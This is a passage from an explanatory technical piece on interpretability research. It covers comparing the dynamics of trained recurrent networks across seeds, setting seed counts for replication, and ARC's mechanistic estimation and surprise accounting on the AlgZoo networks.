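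Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the three-bit task and compressed each state to 10 numbers. They joined the compressed states from 75 time points into vectors of 750 numbers, then reduced each vector to 100. Comparing geometry separated the architectures, but DSA distances were close to zero and hardly distinguished them. This agrees with the 2019 result in newly trained networks, though Ostrow and colleagues used that result as the known answer to check their method.

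They also tested the reverse case, using three kinds of noisy network that made decisions in different ways. One kind used two attractors, another used a line attractor, and the third used a single stable point. They chose inputs that made the networks' average paths indistinguishable, and DSA still separated the three kinds almost perfectly. The noise helped because it supplied small disturbances like the 0.1 in the example above.

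DSA distances need a baseline because they can be above zero even when the underlying dynamics are identical. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared copies of one attractor with different noise added. DSA changed less with the amount of noise than two geometric measures did, but its values were the furthest from zero. Comparing separate samples of trajectories from one network gives a suitable baseline. Untrained networks are another useful control. Guilhot and colleagues' results suggest that Mamba may learn simple tasks without changing its recurrent dynamics, in which case two Mamba models could match without having learned the same thing.

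A more basic objection comes from Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*. Two systems have the same dynamics if relabelling the states of one gives the other, a relation called topological conjugacy. The correct relabelling need not correspond to a rotation or reflection. Take

$$A_x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

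A change of coordinates turns one into the other, but it involves a shear, so step 4 gives a distance of about 0.85. Ostrow's method rescales the data during compression, which would remove this mismatch if no directions were dropped. Nonlinear relabellings are harder to correct. The opposite error is also possible, because a rotation can make the matrices of some non-conjugate systems identical.

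Godara and colleagues propose searching only among alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. In their tests on a one-variable system, this recognised disguised copies that DSA missed. But they gave their method a family of relabellings that contained the right one, and nobody comparing two trained networks would have that. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA also ignores how inputs affect the dynamics. DSA is therefore useful for finding networks that deserve a closer look, but a small distance doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because the networks' fixed points and responses to interventions must also agree.

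### What raises or lowers the variety

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much solutions vary in 3,400 plain networks, with 50 seeds per condition. "Solution degeneracy" is the usual name for this variety. They measured it in three ways:

- For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks.
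- For weights, they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference.
- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Stronger feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
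| Larger network | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

Feature learning means that training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of mostly reusing the random patterns it started with. The result for larger networks depends on holding the amount of feature learning constant. In ordinary training, a larger network tends to change its features less, which can make the dynamics more varied.

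In the study in the first row, the networks' dynamics converged as tasks became harder, while their weights moved further apart. Different weights are therefore poor evidence of different mechanisms. Huang and colleagues also found a practical way to narrow the range of solutions. When they required networks that compared two pulses to report the size of the difference as well as its sign, the dynamics became more consistent.

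An average distance can't show whether networks fall into distinct groups. Suppose 25 networks use one mechanism and 25 use another, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them. Of the 1,225 pairs, 625 differ, so the average is 0.51. Fifty networks that all differ moderately from one another could have the same average. The behavioural measure has a similar limit, because two networks can make equally large errors for different reasons. An analyst should look at all the pairwise distances and then examine a network from each apparent group.

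### Training networks away from the known solution

If every seed finds the same mechanism, either the task requires it or ordinary training prefers it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, devised a way to tell these apart, called iterative neural similarity deflation. They train a reference network, then train a second network on the same task with a penalty for resembling the first:

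$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda S, \qquad S = 1 - \min_M \frac{\lVert XM - Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the task error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, $X$ is the new network's activity and $Y$ is the reference network's. $S$ is the share of the reference activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's. The part of each network's activity that drives the output is removed before $S$ is computed, since two networks that give the same answers must share that part. Each new network is penalized for resembling any of the earlier ones.

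The direction of the prediction matters. Suppose the new network copied the reference solution and added unrelated activity with 99 times the variance. The reference network could predict only 1% of the new network's activity, so a penalty based on that prediction would be very small despite the copy. Qian and Pehlevan chose to predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. That prediction would be perfect, and the penalty would be at its maximum.

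For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On context-dependent integration, all 40 developed the familiar line attractors. The penalised networks instead used oscillating activity, and the fixed points that remained were unstable and did not directly store the total. On the three-bit task, the penalised networks stored memories without fixed-point attractors. Some alternative solutions performed better under difficult conditions that were absent from training.

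So networks can do these tasks without fixed-point memory, even though ordinary training reliably produces it. Repeating a result over more seeds could not have revealed this, because networks trained from different seeds still share the same training method and its biases.

A later paper, *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), helps explain the preference. Its main example is a linear network that receives a number and must reproduce it after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights keeps the number in a single pattern of activity that sustains itself and fades very slowly. Ordinary training from small initial weights finds a similar solution.

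Minimising activity instead favours a long chain of patterns. The activity encoding the number stays weak as it passes along the chain, and the network amplifies it just before the readout. For a delay $\tau$ and $N$ neurons, Qian and Pehlevan prove that the total activity can't fall below $\tau/N$, and they construct a chain that comes within a factor of about three of this bound. Such networks need large weights, and noise disrupts them more. Penalising activity during training may therefore produce a different mechanism from penalising weights, so a replication should copy both penalties.

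### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Researchers can also compare the algorithms of two networks before anyone has described them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They can't test every possible network, so they generate a sample of variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged.

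If two models share an explanation, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. Each round of the test makes two such comparisons, one starting from each model, and scores 1 whenever a model's own variant is at least as close as the other model. If $s$ is the total after $n$ rounds, the result is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

With 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. The congruity is 1 if a model's own variant is closer in 100 of them and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

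Sun and Toneva checked the method on transformers they had programmed with six known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count duplicates. On the task of completing sentences with names, the averages within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. The low average between families agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two.

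The method is promising but would need changes for recurrent networks. It compares two models by whether one's activity is a linear transformation of the other's, and the 2019 study found that this kind of geometry varies with architecture even when the fixed points match. Two recurrent networks with the same mechanism could therefore get a low score. A measure of dynamics would suit step-by-step comparisons better. The method also needs a reliable circuit for each model, because a change to an overlooked part might alter the algorithm.

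### A protocol for new seeds

There is no standard number of seeds. If a mechanism appears in a fraction $p$ of training runs, all of $n$ independent runs will show it with probability $p^n$. When all $n$ runs do show it, the one-sided exact 95% lower confidence bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability equals 5%, or $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Seeds, all showing the mechanism | Lowest compatible rate |
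|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A mechanism found in five of five seeds could thus be absent from almost half of all training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban analysis also covered five seeds, counting the original. The network in which researchers first found a mechanism should not count, because they chose the hypothesis to fit it. Excluding it from a set of five leaves four of four, which lowers the bound to 47%. All 200 networks that Langdon and Engel trained suppressed the irrelevant input, which would put the rate above 98% if the runs were independent samples from one training procedure.

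Five seeds may be enough to show that a mechanism recurs across runs, but they can easily miss an alternative. If 20% of runs learn a second mechanism, the chance of not seeing it is 33% with five seeds and about 4% with 14. For a claim that a mechanism is typical, 20 to 30 seeds seems a reasonable target when training takes little compute. For models that take more compute to train, a researcher can use fewer seeds and report the upper bound on how common an unseen mechanism could be.

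A replication could go as follows.

1. Write down a result that would count against the claim. For the three-bit task, the claim might require eight stable fixed points, and also that patching in a state from another memory changes the output to match in at least 90% of trials.
2. Fix the number of seeds, the architecture, the training data, the penalties and the stopping rule before training. Also fix the analysis settings, such as the constant input and the cutoff for a fixed point.
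3. Tune the analysis on the discovery network, then run it unchanged on the new ones. If it includes a circuit search, repeat the search on fresh data from one network, so that instability in the search doesn't pass for a difference between seeds.
4. Include networks that should fail, such as untrained ones and ones trained away from the known solution. A test that these networks pass is too lenient.
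5. Run the interventions on every seed. If that costs too much, choose a random subset before seeing the fixed points or DSA distances.
6. Report how many runs started, how many learned the task, how many could be analysed and how many showed the mechanism. Describe what the others did.

The last step can change the conclusion. Suppose that of 20 training runs, two never learn the task, three have an unexpected number of fixed points, and 15 show the mechanism. Discarding the three gives 15 of 15, with a lower bound of 82%. Counting them as failures gives 15 of 18, or 83%, with a lower bound of 62%. Reporting both figures is best if the researcher suspects that the search missed some fixed points in those three. The two runs that never learned the task don't count against the mechanism, but they belong in the report because another team with a different stopping rule might have kept them.

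These bounds apply only to runs that share a training procedure. Thirty seeds of a GRU don't show how often the finding recurs in LSTMs, and pooling the two would hide a mechanism that only one of them learns. A claim about several architectures needs a separate count for each.

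## Explaining all of a small network's performance

A mechanism that appears in every seed may still account for only part of what each network does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, sets a stricter standard. According to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), an explanation of a trained network should yield a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy calculated from its weights without running it on sample inputs. A faithfulness score does not meet this standard because researchers obtain it by running the circuit on a sample.

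The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an analysis of a network's structure suggests an average output of 0. The analyst then tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only $100/2^n$, because nothing yet known about the structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* applies the same rule inside the network. If two neurons were correlated in 100 runs, the analyst can't assume they are correlated in general and has to derive the correlation from the weights.

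The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require a proof, however. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs give very loose guarantees for large networks because they have to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts. A mechanistic estimate may assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection, just as most people would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Such an estimate can be wrong, so ARC uses two tests to judge its quality.

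### Competing with random sampling

The first test compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling at the same computing cost. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, the expected squared error from $N$ random inputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

At 95% accuracy and 10,000 samples, the variance of the sampled accuracy is 0.0475/10,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much compute as 10,000 runs should therefore have a typical error of 0.2 points or less. With only enough compute for 100 runs, it could be off by about 2 points.

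A crude estimate can easily fail this test. An analyst who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions might guess that it is right 10% of the time. If the network is right 95% of the time, the squared error of that guess is 0.72, while the expected squared error from a single random run is 0.0475.

An estimate could also be close by luck, or because someone wrote the measured accuracy into the explanation. Hilton's remedy is to add enough noise to the network's weights to change its accuracy substantially, and to average the method's squared error over many noisy copies. A method that always returned 95% would do badly on these copies.

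ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always at least match sampling if it is given a suitable explanation of the network that is not much longer than the network itself. It calls this the matching sampling principle. With a good explanation, a mechanistic method should sometimes do far better than sampling. Suppose a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, and multiplying them gives the probability of failure, $10^{-18}$. Observing the failure directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

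### Counting bits of surprise

The second test, surprise accounting, asks how much of the network's success still looks like a coincidence. It adds two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on that could have turned out otherwise. For example, checking that a weight is positive adds one bit if both signs were equally likely. The second term measures how unlikely the network's performance remains once those facts are known.

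ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits, and the total falls to 107. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so for every input one of the halves is TRUE. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total falls to 23.

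ARC compares the total surprise with the number of bits of optimization that selected the network. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies about 10 bits. If the total surprise is no larger, ARC counts the network as fully understood. The optimization applied by training is harder to measure, but the number of bits needed to store the weights gives an upper limit.

### Finding the second-largest number

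AlgZoo is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC released in January 2026. The family that ARC has studied most reads $n$ numbers and reports the position of the second largest. Each network has $d$ hidden neurons:

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + u x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = A h_n.$$

The vector $u$ has $d$ numbers, $W$ has $d^2$ and $A$ has $nd$, so the network has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters. The inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the largest logit is the network's answer.

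| Neurons | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

With two inputs, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. Hilton gives weights that always find it:

$$u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

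For the inputs 3 and 1, the state goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2), and the logits are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. In general, the first neuron ends at $x_2 - x_1$ if that is positive, the second ends at $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive, and the active neuron determines the answer.

The trained 10-parameter network works in nearly the same way. Its two logits differ by $a_1x_1 - a_2x_2$, where the positive coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on which of six wedges of the input plane contains the point $(x_1, x_2)$. Four wedges lie entirely on one side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. In each of these, the correct coefficient is the larger one, so the answer is always right. The other two wedges contain the line, so the coefficients need to be equal there, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

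This small mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary away from the line by 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. The two slivers between the boundary and the line together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of $2\pi$, which predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, because 13,000 runs contain only one error on average.

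The explanation uses about 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones, 4 for the four easy wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. Hilton says this "plausibly" matches the optimization that training applied, but does not measure that optimization separately. The error-rate estimate is therefore much better supported than the claim of full understanding.

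### Symmetries in the 32-parameter network

The same method becomes laborious for a second network with three inputs and four neurons. The first network divides its input space into six linear pieces, while the second could have up to 110, based on the number of ways its neurons can switch on and off. Checking every piece would take more computation and add many bits of surprise.

ARC therefore looked for approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several pieces. The hand-built two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps its two neurons and swaps its logits, so checking half of the input plane also covers the other half. In a trained network, such symmetries hold only roughly, and treating them as exact makes the estimate less accurate.

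ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network that use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. They are roughly as efficient as sampling. The analysis also led to a hand-built network of the same kind with 99.99% accuracy. This is good evidence that ARC understands how such a network can do the task, but an explanation of the trained network also has to account for its extra errors.

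### Five neurons out of sixteen

Checking every piece is infeasible for the 432-parameter network. If each weight takes 32 bits, the network takes 13,824 bits to store, so an explanation with one bit per piece would exceed the limit after 13,824 pieces. ARC instead looked for neurons with recognisable roles.

It found a group that is nearly isolated from the other neurons. After rescaling, and with the small weights ignored, four of its members follow these rules, where a prime marks the new value:

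$$n_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4),$$
$$n_6' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x), \qquad n_7' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x).$$

Neurons 2 and 4 together store the largest number so far. If their sum is $m$, the next sum is $m + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - m)$, which is the larger of $m$ and $x$. The inputs 3, 1, 5 and 2 give:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
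|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest input, which is 5 − 2 = 3 at the end. Neuron 6 does the same calculation but leaves out the input before the latest one. Without the 5, the largest number is 3, so neuron 6 holds 3 − 2 = 1. The two values differ, so the omitted input must have been the largest, and the second largest must be 3. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the input one step further back.

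ARC extended this pattern to every position and built by hand a network that is 99% accurate. This design needs 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be an exact copy of it. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the approximations in the rules above become less accurate for the more complex neurons. Most importantly, ARC could not use what it knew to produce a competitive estimate of the 95.3% accuracy. *AlgZoo* presents this as an open challenge and says that success would be a major research breakthrough.

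### Progress since January 2026

Readers soon attempted the challenge. One approximated four neurons as a linear function of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depended on how long ago the largest had arrived. This fit explained 99.2% of the variance, but under ARC's rules, a good fit to observed activity is only a hypothesis until someone derives it from the weights.

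Keane tracked which neurons ReLU sets to zero at each step. Once this pattern is known, the rest of the computation is linear and reduces to matrix multiplication. When the largest number comes before the second largest, each gap between their positions produces a different pattern, which may be how the network records the gap. The network was always right when every input except the largest two was set to zero, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight inputs.

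The largest two numbers can occupy 90 ordered pairs of positions, all equally likely. To estimate the network's accuracy, an analyst could estimate the error rate for each pair and take the average. The hard part would be calculating from the weights how often the other eight inputs change the answer. Keane's analysis does not yet include such an estimate.

ARC has made more progress on networks without recurrence. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. More accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, up to a chosen order $K$, which describe how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers,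 the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

ARC conjectures that the method's squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. The ratio $L/n$ is 1/64 for four layers of 256 neurons, but 0.625 for the 432-parameter network, which unrolls into ten layers of 16 neurons. With $K = 3$, $(L/n)^K$ is about 0.000004 for the first network and 0.24 for the second, so the method would probably do poorly on the unrolled network even if its weights were random and independent. Its weights are instead trained, and the same ones are used at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, because shared weights make unexpected structure more likely.

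In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The contest also uses random layered networks, but with 32 layers. *Predicting a network without running*, by the participant jamesrahenry, reported that carefully chosen samples still gave the best results in the first phase. Trained networks are further from being explained. ARC's plan depends on finding the structure that training adds to the weights, and *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

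### Is a partial account enough?

Many interpretability researchers would accept an account that predicts the effects of interventions or helps with a practical task. On this view, the study of the Sokoban agent succeeded when it predicted that stronger kernels would let the network solve larger levels, although nobody can calculate the agent's solve rate from its weights. An accuracy estimate may not help someone who needs to know where to intervene to change a behaviour. ARC itself expects that a complete explanation, which an algorithm would use, could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

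Comparing an explanation with a simpler method on a practical task can also be a strict test. Maps that translate combinations of neurons into concepts, which researchers once had high hopes for, generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. The maps' plausible labels had hidden this weakness.

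The argument for explaining a network completely is that a partial explanation can miss how it fails. ARC can say almost exactly what neurons 2 and 4 do in the 432-parameter network, but this doesn't show which 4.7% of sequences the network gets wrong. This problem is most serious for rare failures, because neither ordinary testing nor an account of typical behaviour is likely to reveal them. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the centre's executive director, adds that if we don't know why a network works, we can't tell which changes in its inputs would make it stop working.

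That essay describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that every computational regularity has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. The essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one reader asked for a less ambitious version of the programme that would improve and check the assumptions analysts already make. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far and did not claim to rebut it fully.

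Understanding what individual neurons do would not settle the dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi called this an important update but rejected the idea that interpretability would soon be solved. The 432-parameter network shows why both can be right, since several of its neurons have clear functions but there is still no good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

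The appropriate standard depends on the claim. Interventions are enough to show that a circuit causes a behaviour, but a claim that a network will almost never fail needs something closer to ARC's standard. An intermediate standard is to predict how much an intervention will reduce accuracy before measuring it, which is a harder test than showing that accuracy falls. For example, if an analyst weakened the connection from neuron 4 to neuron 2 from 1 to 0.9, the network in the example above would store the largest number as about 4.8 instead of 5, and the analyst would have to predict the resulting loss of accuracy.
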